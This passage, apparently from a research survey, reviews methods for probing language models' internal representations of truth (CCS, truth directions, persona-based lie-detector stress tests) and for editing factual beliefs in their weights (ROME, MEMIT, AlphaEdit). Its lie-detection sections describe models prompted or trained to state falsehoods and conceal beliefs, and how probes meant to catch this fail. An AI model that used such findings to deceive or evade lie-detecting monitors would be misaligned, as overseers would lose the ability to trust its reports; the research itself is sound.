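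A smaller experiment by Burns and colleagues came closer to the original purpose. They put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to make the models more likely to continue with wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS apparently recovered answers that the model had available but didn't give, though the evidence comes from a single model.

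### Why the loss doesn't single out knowledge

CCS assumes that few features of a model's activations other than truth behave consistently under negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. Probes on the last layer gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each group were true. They had learned to detect the word "not", which normalisation was supposed to hide. Each pair contains exactly one negated sentence, so a probe that detects "not" can nearly minimise the loss.

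Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. For any property of a question, such as being more than ten words long, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If a probe has p_yes = h and p_no = 1 − h, the first term of the loss is (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², which is zero. The second term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also zero because one of them always is. So a probe that answers "yes" to every question of more than ten words and "no" to every other question has the lowest possible loss.

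Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a CCS probe answers a question correctly, with p_yes = 0.9 and p_no = 0.2. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 reverses the answer, but the sum of the two probabilities still differs from 1 by 0.1. Doing this for a chosen set of questions can turn the probe into a classifier for any yes-or-no property. The original loss slightly favours low probabilities, but if it is adjusted to treat high and low probabilities alike, the new probe has exactly the same loss as the old one.

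The theorems don't imply that training will arrive at such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute every property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt about a film review. CCS and two other methods that work without labels could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones. The other two sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and CCS did so for only some of the random values its probe started from.

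In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion from a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The methods now predicted Alice's opinion, not whether the review was positive. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the methods may not have represented her as having an opinion, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Their next experiment is harder to explain by word matching. Alice classified short texts by topic and always gave a wrong answer if the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt left out her answer for the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer when that text was about a company, and they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic.

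Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that adding logical requirements would fix CCS, even if they excluded banana and shed. The probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. Testing more laws of probability would rule out some properties like this, but far from all. Farquhar and colleagues add that other people's beliefs are roughly as coherent as the model's own, and a model that has to predict what people write will represent many of them.

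Burns suggested that there might be only a few coherent candidates, so that researchers could list them and work out which was the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because representations of what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe are all useful for predicting text on the internet. Experiments could in principle settle how many there are, but researchers with the full list would still need a way to tell which was the model's belief.

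Consistency probably also contributed little to the original results. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the direction in which the activations for the two answers differ most, without checking whether the answers are logically consistent. Scott Emmons calculated from the published figures that it was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. Comparing the same question with two different answers seems to account for most of CCS's performance. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, ordinary probes trained with labels performed well throughout, so the banana and Alice results are not evidence against such probes.

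### Two directions for truth

Researchers who kept using labels had to explain the failure on negated statements. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark assembled short, uncontroversial statements about topics such as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, in both affirmative and negated versions, and looked at how the activations for true and false ones are arranged. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found two relevant directions in the activations. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. The other, t_P, depends on a statement's polarity, pointing from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones.

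A simplified calculation shows how this could produce scores below 50%. The step from false to true is t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements will tend to point along t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, its output on a negated statement changes from false to true in proportion to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

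If t_P is the longer of the two, this is negative, and the probe gives true negated statements lower scores than false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were not linear, but something similar may have happened to them. Their attempt to fix this might have failed because they added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so the probes could fit most of the data without separating the two directions.

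With enough statements of both kinds, researchers can estimate t_G by itself and use it as the probe. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complicated lies. Bürger and colleagues found the same pair of directions in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. This is good evidence that different models represent the truth of simple statements similarly, and that the failure on negation came from the choice of training data. But t_G, like the earlier probes, might be tracking something else that usually accompanies truth.

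### Representations that change during a conversation

Most of these experiments used single statements or short prompts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked questions at various points in longer conversations, mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They followed each yes-or-no question with each answer in turn and trained a linear probe on the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probe's score for the false answer from its score for the true one, then added up the margins across a set of questions. For example, if the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2 at the start of a conversation, the margin is 5. If they later score −1 and 2, the margin is −3, and the probe now classifies the false answer as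 true.

In the first conversation, which was very short, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the margin on unrelated science questions became negative. The probe might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, since finetuned models are normally supposed to give the true one. Lampinen and colleagues ruled out this explanation, the most obvious alternative to truth, by training a new probe on data that also included opposite-day examples, with the true answers still labelled as true.

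They then used two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. On general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, the margin stayed positive in both conversations, and Gemma answered 95% correctly. On questions about the conversation's topic, the margin became negative. Gemma's answers changed in the same way, and its correct answers to the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero. The chakra result is clearer, because the label for questions like "Do you experience qualia?" depends on a disputed view about machine consciousness.

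In both conversations, Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma replies it hadn't written and presented them as its own. The results were similar when they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, one arguing that it was conscious and the other that it wasn't, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The margin hardly moved after the model had written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. It partly recovered when a user asked the model to review the chakra conversation and the model criticised what it had said. The effects were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma than in the larger one, and the 4-billion version showed little change.

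Lampinen and colleagues think that the model is playing a role and that its representations adapt to the role. This explanation fits the debate best, since a person who argued both sides of a question wouldn't change her mind with every speech. If they are right, the probe was detecting the view of whichever character was speaking, which early in a conversation happens to be the accurate assistant. This would be the same problem as detecting Alice's opinion, but in a probe trained with labels. Alternatively, the model's belief may really have changed and changed back. An interpretationist might accept this for the chakra conversation, where the answers changed along with the activations, but it would be strange to say that the model's belief reverses with every turn of a debate.

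CCS was even less reliable. Lampinen and colleagues trained 100 CCS probes and kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly outside a conversation. After the long conversations, these 70 probes often did worse than chance even on general questions.

### Fifteen personas and three confounds

If a probe can follow a character's view, researchers have to decide whose belief it should report. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose the default assistant's belief, which they define as what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They checked for consistency by asking each question five times. Any statement that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, even if the model is only playing a part. This is a broad definition of lying, but it suits their purpose, since a user who reads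 a false medical claim is misinformed whether or not the model was playing a part.

The researchers gave three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, 15 personas through prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." Five personas exist in the real world, such as the astrologer and the conspiracy theorist, five come from fiction, such as a wizard from Harry Potter, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician who believes in bloodletting. Each persona got about 100 questions that it would answer wrongly. The conspiracy theorist, for example, was asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. Each model answered every question twice, once as the persona and once as the ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only the questions on which all three models gave a true answer as the assistant and a false one as the persona, which left 1,486 questions and 8,916 answers.

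In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could do well by detecting the persona prompt, because every false answer came after one. In the second test, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, so in the true answer the conspiracy theorist appeared to affirm that the landing was real. They scored each probe by the share of true-false pairs in which it ranked the true answer higher. As with Smolin and Wilder's concordance, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means that the probe usually ranks the false answer higher.

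Many probes did much worse in the second test. Von Klinski and colleagues suspected three confounds, which are properties that usually accompany truth but are not truth itself. For each confound, they built a test in which the property always accompanies the false answer.

The first possibility is that a probe detects how likely the model is to give an answer, rather than whether the model believes it. After finetuning, a model is generally more likely to produce true answers than false ones, and in this dataset the assistant's true answers were more likely than the persona's false ones in 83% of pairs. To separate likelihood from belief, the researchers used a quiz that gives a point for each wrong answer and none for a right one. After many rounds in which the model appears to have played for points, the wrong answer to the next question is always more likely than the right one.

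The second possible confound is agreement with a persona's belief. The prompt tells the model that it is playing Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that its answer may agree or disagree with her. A probe that tracks the character's belief will score 13 higher than 42. Obedience can't explain that result, because the prompt doesn't tell the model which answer to give.

Third, a probe may learn to detect broken rules rather than falsehood, because developers train models both to be honest and to follow instructions, so a lie normally breaks a rule. In this test, the model is told to answer in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, and a wrong sum appears in square brackets, which follows it.

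The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. All the probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. The researchers count eight earlier probes, and they adapted one of them to make the version with facts in chat format.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
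| Simple facts, chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful, without labels | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, with labels | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
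| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| The new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The exception scored 0.96, but that is hardly a success, because it got two of the other four tests backwards and did only moderately well on the rest. The "Did you lie?" probe shows that an ordinary test can mislead. It scored 0.90 when each answer came after its own prompt, but 0.33 when both came after the persona's prompt. It scored 0.99 when both came after the ordinary assistant's prompt, so the low score isn't a reaction to answers that the model hadn't written for that prompt.

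The new probe uses the same kind of facts about cities and Spanish words as Marks and Tegmark's, plus some chemical symbols. It reads the activations at the marker that ends the assistant's turn, which carries little meaning and is the same for every answer. The important addition is a set of questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the prompt might say "No matter the question, always answer with No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest, though it breaks the instruction and the model gives it less than 1% of the probability shared between the two answers, so the probe can't predict such labels from likelihood or compliance. The score on the compliance test was 0.11 without these questions and 1.00 with them, even when the researchers left out the chemical symbols.

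Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confound tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to produce them. The scores on personas are more impressive. The probe was trained on cities, vocabulary and chemical symbols, without any personas, but it still sorted true from false answers about the Moon landing and the causes of cholera. It was the only probe to average at least 0.90 in both persona tests on the two Gemma models. One earlier probe, trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt, did slightly better on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the persona's prompt (0.93 against 0.90). In the same test on Gemma 3, the new probe scored only 0.69 for the wizard, and on every model its lowest score was for a fictional persona. This may be because the model was trained on so much text about these invented worlds that it mixes facts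 about them with facts about the real one.

Researchers probably haven't found all the confounds. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but 0.17 with the persona prompt, so something those tests don't cover must have caused the low score.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on answers that went against an instruction, but its readings still reversed. Both groups tested Gemma 3 27B. Lampinen's group used long conversations and read the activations at "Yes" or "No", while von Klinski's group used a one-sentence prompt and a single question, and read them at the end of the answer. Perhaps several pages of mystical conversation change the assistant's view and a short instruction to play a flat-earther leaves it in place. Differences between the probes could also explain the different results. Running von Klinski's probe on the chakra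 conversation would help to find out, and von Klinski and colleagues suggest long conversations as a subject for later work.

Sturgeon's group had reported that a model's representations of truth stay largely intact when it plays a historical figure, which agrees with the new probe's results. But von Klinski and colleagues note that the false statements in the Sturgeon group's experiment were in the user's message, so it was unclear whether the model itself would have made them.

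Developers can also train a model to give false answers in known circumstances, which is a harder test for a probe than prompting the model to lie. Experimenters know the answer the model gives in other circumstances, so they can check whether the probe still detects it when the model gives the opposite answer. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports that probes that did well on prompted lies did much worse on models trained to conceal their beliefs.

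### How far probes meet the four conditions

Probes trained with labels meet the accuracy condition on simple, settled facts. They can partly meet the coherence condition, because a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements treats a claim and its negation as opposites. But coherence also covers other logical relations, and the chakra results are hard to reconcile with a single coherent view unless one attributes the later answers to a different character.

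It now seems more likely that models represent truth uniformly than it did to Levinstein and Herrmann in 2023. A direction found using statements about cities and Spanish words also separates true from false statements about medicine and astronomy, so models don't seem to represent truth separately for every subject. It is more doubtful that they represent it uniformly across contexts, which monitoring a chatbot would also require.

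The evidence is weakest on whether models use the information that probes detect. A probe that sorts finished answers correctly may be detecting information that had no influence on those answers. Researchers test for influence by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its output changes. Li, Patel and colleagues reported in 2023 that they could elicit truthful answers from a model by steering it, which suggests that models make some use of such directions.

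Lampinen and colleagues tried steering Gemma at different points in a conversation. They used a direction, found at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the right answer to a question was yes. Pushing the model's activations along it at the start of a conversation made the model more inclined to say yes to everything. The same push had much the same effect after the conversation about consciousness, but after the one about chakras it made the model more inclined to say no. The direction clearly affects the output, but its effect is too unstable for a researcher to rely on. Their main experiment used a different direction, read after the answer, when it could no longer have influenced that answer.

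A push towards "yes" might also make the model more agreeable without changing what it believes. The umbrella example suggests a better test. A researcher could push the activations for "A viper is a vertebrate" towards falsehood, then check whether the model denies that vipers must have brains and leaves them out of a museum display of backbones. Agreeableness would not explain those results.

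## Correcting a belief by editing the weights

Steering changes a model's answers only while someone is applying it. To correct a mistaken belief permanently, an engineer has to change the weights, and retraining a large model to correct one fact would cost too much. Model editing makes a small change to the weights to alter one chosen fact and leave the rest unchanged. It could fix errors or keep a model up to date. It also helps researchers study belief, because they can see which other answers change along with the edited one.

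### What a good edit must do

As in the viper example, Hase and colleagues require an edit to carry over to paraphrases and entailed claims and to leave independent claims unchanged, even those about the same animal. They also measure how the edit affects the model's accuracy on everything else.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the only three measures that researchers originally used. An edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer to the edited question, generalizable if it gives the same answer to rewordings of that question, and local if its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. These measures don't test whether the model accepts what follows from the new answer, so a model could score perfectly on all three and still deny that vipers have brains.

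These requirements conflict. An edit that made a model answer "true" to every statement about animals would correct its answers about the viper, including paraphrases and the statement about the viper's brain, but it would also make the model say that an octopus is a vertebrate. An edit that affected only the exact sentence would leave other answers unchanged, but users who reworded the question would still get the old answer.

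### Gradient descent and learned optimisers

The simplest way to edit a model is to train it a little more on one example. The engineer calculates a loss, ℓ(x, y*) = −ln p(y* | x), where x is the claim and y* is the desired answer. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and at 0.9 it would be 0.11. She then works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

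θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(x, y*)

Here θ is the full list of weights, ∇ℓ is the list of those effects (the gradient), and η sets the size of the step. A few dozen steps are often enough to change the answer. The formula has no term for octopuses or Chile, so other answers may change too. The engineer can limit the damage only by choosing the number and size of the steps carefully.

A learned optimiser replaces this fixed rule with a second neural network, g. It takes the claim, the model's current answer ŷ, the desired answer and the current weights, and outputs a change to the weights:

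θ* = θ + g(x, ŷ, y*, θ)

Researchers train g on thousands of practice edits. After each one, they measure how well the edited model meets the requirements and adjust g to improve the result. With enough training, g should learn to correct one claim without changing others.

Hase's group started from KnowledgeEditor, a learned optimiser by De Cao and colleagues, and changed its training. They named their training objective SLAG, for "sequential, local, and generalizing". The loss for one edit is

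L = λ₁ℓ(x, y*) + λ₂ℓ(x_P, y*) + λ₃ℓ(x_E, y_E) + λ₄KL(x_N) + λ₅KL(x_R)

where the experimenters choose the factors λ₁ to λ₅ and average each term over the examples they have.

| Term | Viper example | What raises the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ(x, y*) | "A viper is a vertebrate" | The edited model still gives "true" a low probability |
| ℓ(x_P, y*) | "Vipers are vertebrates" | The correction doesn't carry over to a paraphrase |
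| ℓ(x_E, y_E) | "A viper has a brain" | The edited model gets an entailed claim wrong |
| KL(x_N) | "A viper is venomous" | The probabilities for a similar but independent claim move |
| KL(x_R) | "Chile is a country" | The probabilities for a randomly chosen claim move |

KL is a standard measure of how far the edited model's probabilities have moved from the original ones:

KL(x) = Σ p_new(y | x) ln [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)]

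The sum runs over the possible answers y. If the probability that vipers are venomous stays at 0.9, KL is zero, and if it falls to 0.6, KL is 0.31.

The sequential part of SLAG prepares g for several edits in a row. The experimenters add up the losses for a series of edits, each of which starts from the weights that the previous one left behind:

L(edit 1; θ₀) + L(edit 2; θ₁) + … + L(edit r; θᵣ₋₁)

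No dataset had examples for all five terms, and the terms didn't always help. Training with the paraphrase term raised success on paraphrases by 17 percentage points for the Wikidata questions but made no difference on zsRE. With the entailment term, success on entailed claims was 4.6 points lower, a difference within the margin of error.

These experiments date from 2021 and used the same small models as the group's consistency tests. Ordinary gradient descent was hard to beat for single edits. On zsRE it produced the desired answer 99.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for SLAG and 84.7% for KnowledgeEditor with its original training. After ten successive edits, gradient descent fell to 82.7%. SLAG reached 87.6% when g had been trained on sequences of ten edits, but only 0.1% when g had been trained on single edits, presumably because that training never included weights that had already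 been edited. On true-or-false claims, ordinary optimisers did better overall, even after ten edits.

Successful edits still had wide side effects. After a single gradient edit to a Wikidata question, the model kept its answer to another question about the same person only 41% of the time. Correcting its answer about Mary Good's award, for example, would often change its answer about where she had studied. Few of these other answers had been right before the edit. On zsRE, models kept about 96% of their right answers after an edit and about 75% of their wrong ones. This makes the damage less serious and suggests that many of the wrong answers were guesses rather than settled beliefs.

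### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Gradient descent changes whichever weights lower the loss, whereas a third family of methods first looks for where the model recalls a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the normal run, the model answered "Seattle". They then added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the activations at one token in one layer to their values from the normal run. If this brought "Seattle" back, those activations carried the information the model needed.

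Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15's original output at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward network, and little came from attention.

Meng and colleagues therefore treat one weight matrix in that small network, W, as a memory. A list of numbers that identifies the subject, the key k, goes in, and a list that carries facts about the subject, the value v = Wk, comes out. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), could move the Space Needle to Paris in three steps. It averages the key over several texts that end in "Space Needle", which gives k*. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris", with a penalty if the model also changes how it completes "The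 Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes W so that k* produces v*. In its simplest form, the change is

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying W_new by k* gives v*, as required. For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) times (k*·k)/(k*·k*). Suppose, for example, that k* is (1, 0) and the key for Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, is (0.6, 0.8). The edit then shifts the output for the market towards Paris by 60% as much as it shifts the output for k*, and it doesn't affect a subject whose key is (0, 1). ROME's full formula also uses statistics about keys from Wikipedia text to change other stored facts as little as possible.

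ROME edits one fact at a time. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe two successors that can make thousands of edits. MEMIT, also by Meng's group, collects the keys of all the new facts in a matrix K₁ and the desired values in V₁, then calculates

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

and spreads the change over several layers. The number λ keeps the calculation stable. For a single fact, with λ close to zero, this is the simple formula again.

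*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds protection for existing facts. The engineer collects keys for facts that should stay the same and restricts the change to directions at right angles to those keys, so their outputs don't change. In the two-number example, the only direction at right angles to the market's key is (0.8, −0.6). The simple formula multiplies the push by the key's product with (1, 0), and the restricted one uses (1, −0.75) instead. The Space Needle's product is still 1, so it gets the full push, but the market's is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so it gets none. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but the number of directions available for such changes is still limited.

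Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of false claims such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. An edit counts as successful if the model then assigns the false answer a higher probability than the true one, for both the original wording and rewordings. For similar subjects, such as another physicist, the true answer should remain more probable.

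| Method | Edited claim | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Gradient descent on one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method to do well in all three columns. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account of where facts are stored, since edits also worked best at the layers their tracing had picked out. In reply, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between locating facts this way and editing them. An edit can succeed at a layer even if the model didn't originally store the fact there.

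### Whether the consequences follow

One limit of ROME, clear from the start, is that an edit may work in only one direction. If an engineer edits "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with the old answer, so she has to make a second edit. A person who believed the first sentence could normally complete the second without being taught it separately.

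Researchers call the other changes an edit should cause its ripple effects. If the Space Needle is in Paris, visitors should be able to pay for tickets in euros. Which currency to bring is a multi-step question, because the model has to combine the edited location with information it already had about Paris. A model that has learned only to put "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in" will recommend dollars. Zhong and colleagues (2023) and Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on such consequences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites both studies as evidence that edits generalise poorly to related beliefs.

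The 2021 results were a little more encouraging. RoBERTa-base got 58.3% of entailed claims right before a SLAG edit and 75.5% afterwards. But if an editor pushes a model towards answering "true", the model may get some entailed claims right by accident.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used simpler tests. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the researchers then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They tried nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with 2,000 edits each. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and to 69.4% of the negated ones, where that answer contradicts the edit.

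Liu and colleagues conclude that editing makes a model associate a name with a word, regardless of what the sentence means. The negation test is weaker evidence for this than they suggest. On another of their four datasets, the same model gave the new answer to only 6.2% of negated prompts. Yoon and colleagues also found that unedited models handle "not" badly, naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain.

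Their true-or-false test is harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with MEMIT, completed 93.4% of the prompts with the new answer. But when the researchers asked it whether statements of the same claims were true, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", it accepted only 37.3%. A general tendency to answer "false" could partly explain the gap. Still, a model that completes the prompt with "English" and then rejects the statement that Darrieux's mother language is English has not changed its belief in any ordinary sense.

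### Editing in realistic use

Editing methods do worst when researchers test them the way people use chatbots. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and MEMIT 55.2%.

They traced the difference mainly to two practices in earlier tests. While the edited model wrote its answer, testers fed it the correct preceding tokens, so after "Wilhelm Conrad" it only had to add "Röntgen". The testers also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which counts as correct if the tester reads only the first two words. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, letting the model finish its answers lowered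 ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some of these failures are weak evidence about belief, since a model that keeps repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" still gives the right name but has lost the ability to stop.

Engineers would also want to make many edits over time. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, the average success rate after 1,000 consecutive edits was roughly 10%, and ROME's was 0.1%. A version of ordinary finetuning had the highest success rates, at 53%, 45% and 23% on three models, but it preserved only 7%, 20% and 0.4% of the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, preserved all of the unrelated answers but gave the new answer only about 2% of the time.

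Yang and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit, which is designed to survive long series of edits. Suresh and Hariharan confirmed its published results at 2,000 edits, where the new answer was more probable than the old one in over 99% of cases on the three models it was first tested on. At 5,000 edits the figure was about 49% on all three, no better than chance. On GPT-J it was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. Nobody has explained this recovery, and it may be an error in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because their layers are structured differently.

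Suresh and Hariharan also noticed that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when their probabilities looked right. They couldn't establish whether the editing or the published code caused this. Newer work has begun to use stricter tests. *EtCon* (2025), for example, has edited models reason step by step and uses a stronger model to judge the whole answer. The experiments by Liu's, Yang's and Suresh's groups all used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how editing would work on the largest models of 2026.

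### Whether the editing problem is well defined

Poor results may mean that the methods need more work, but Hase and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers also haven't settled what a perfect edit would do. Philosophers study this question as belief revision and have disagreed about it for decades. The paper describes twelve problems: five about what an edited model should believe, three about how to build tests, and four about whether models have editable beliefs at all.

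The conclusions a person should draw from a new fact depend on her other beliefs. If she has seen every object in the world except one, and every raven she saw was black, then learning that the last object is a green apple lets her be certain that all ravens are black. If billions of objects were still unseen, learning about the apple would give her almost no evidence for that conclusion. Testers don't know a model's background beliefs, so they can't easily distinguish a bad inference from a reasonable one.

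Some new facts leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Other facts would have consequences that nobody could list. A model that came to believe the moon was made of cheese, for example, would also need a new account of what the Apollo missions brought back. Engineers would still like to be able to correct any belief, however central. Edits also usually lack context. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would want to know who said so, but an editing method gets only the sentence. Finally, working out consequences takes time and computing power that an agent might better use for its task.

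People who build tests face related difficulties. Experts could reasonably disagree about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate species is to be venomous, and an average of their answers might represent none of them. Existing datasets also contain vague claims, such as that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck". Most tests replace a true answer with a false one, but users want errors corrected, which is harder. In 2021, SLAG succeeded in 97.4% of cases when the target was a plausible alternative and in 94.5% when it was the correct answer. Strong models also tend to make errors on difficult subjects, where reliable labels are hardest to get.

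The remaining problems concern the model. It may be more like a database than something with beliefs, in which case the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions. Even if it has beliefs, learning to predict a fixed body of text never required it to revise them, so a few more steps of similar training may not produce anything like revision. It is also unclear which expression of confidence to edit. A model could express 80% confidence that *Cowboy Carter* is Beyoncé's latest album by giving the title a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability near 1 to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it".

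### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

To get an exact standard, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took people and other subjects from Wikidata, made some facts depend on others, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences. Where someone studied, for example, made some occupations more likely. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on the sentences until it had memorised over 90% of 100,000 facts. They also gave the sentences to a Bayesian program, which worked out the probability of each occupation as

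P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all schools. Suppose that 70% of people from school A and 10% of those from school B are film producers. If the program's credence that a woman went to A drops from 0.95 to 0.05, and the rest goes to B, its credence that she is a producer should drop from 0.67 to 0.13.

Hase and colleagues then edited the model by finetuning it on one new fact at a time and compared it with the program. The model almost always gave the new school. When the new school should have changed the most likely occupation, the model gave the right occupation 1% of the time. The average gap between its probabilities and the program's on these questions grew from 0.34 to 0.59. In their example, the model named the new school but still did not accept the statement that the person had studied there, much as in Liu's true-or-false test.

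The 1% probably makes the model look less rational than it was. The program predicts a person's occupation from her school alone and ignores any sentences about her occupation. That is correct in the artificial world, where those sentences came from a random draw based on the school. In the real world, someone who learned that a well-known producer had gone to a different university would rightly still believe she was a producer. The model was also small, and even before the edits it hadn't learned what "and" and "not" mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

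### Whose belief an edit changes

Another problem raised in the critique is that a model may not have a single set of beliefs to edit. Jacob Andreas proposed in 2022 that language models simulate the people who might have written a text, and that only these simulated people have beliefs. An edit meant to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris doesn't specify whose belief should change. It might affect the helpful assistant but not a tour guide the model plays in a story, or it might affect only the character suggested by the edit's wording. This would explain why edits often fail to carry over from one context to another. But so would a crude editing method or a model that was never coherent, and current tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

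One answer is that developers train a model to be a particular assistant, with a fairly stable view of the world. Von Klinski's probe could still detect that view while the model played a flat-earther. An engineer could therefore try to change what the assistant believes and then check the result under several personas. Hase and colleagues accept that training for truthfulness may give a model beliefs of its own, though nobody knows to what extent it does.

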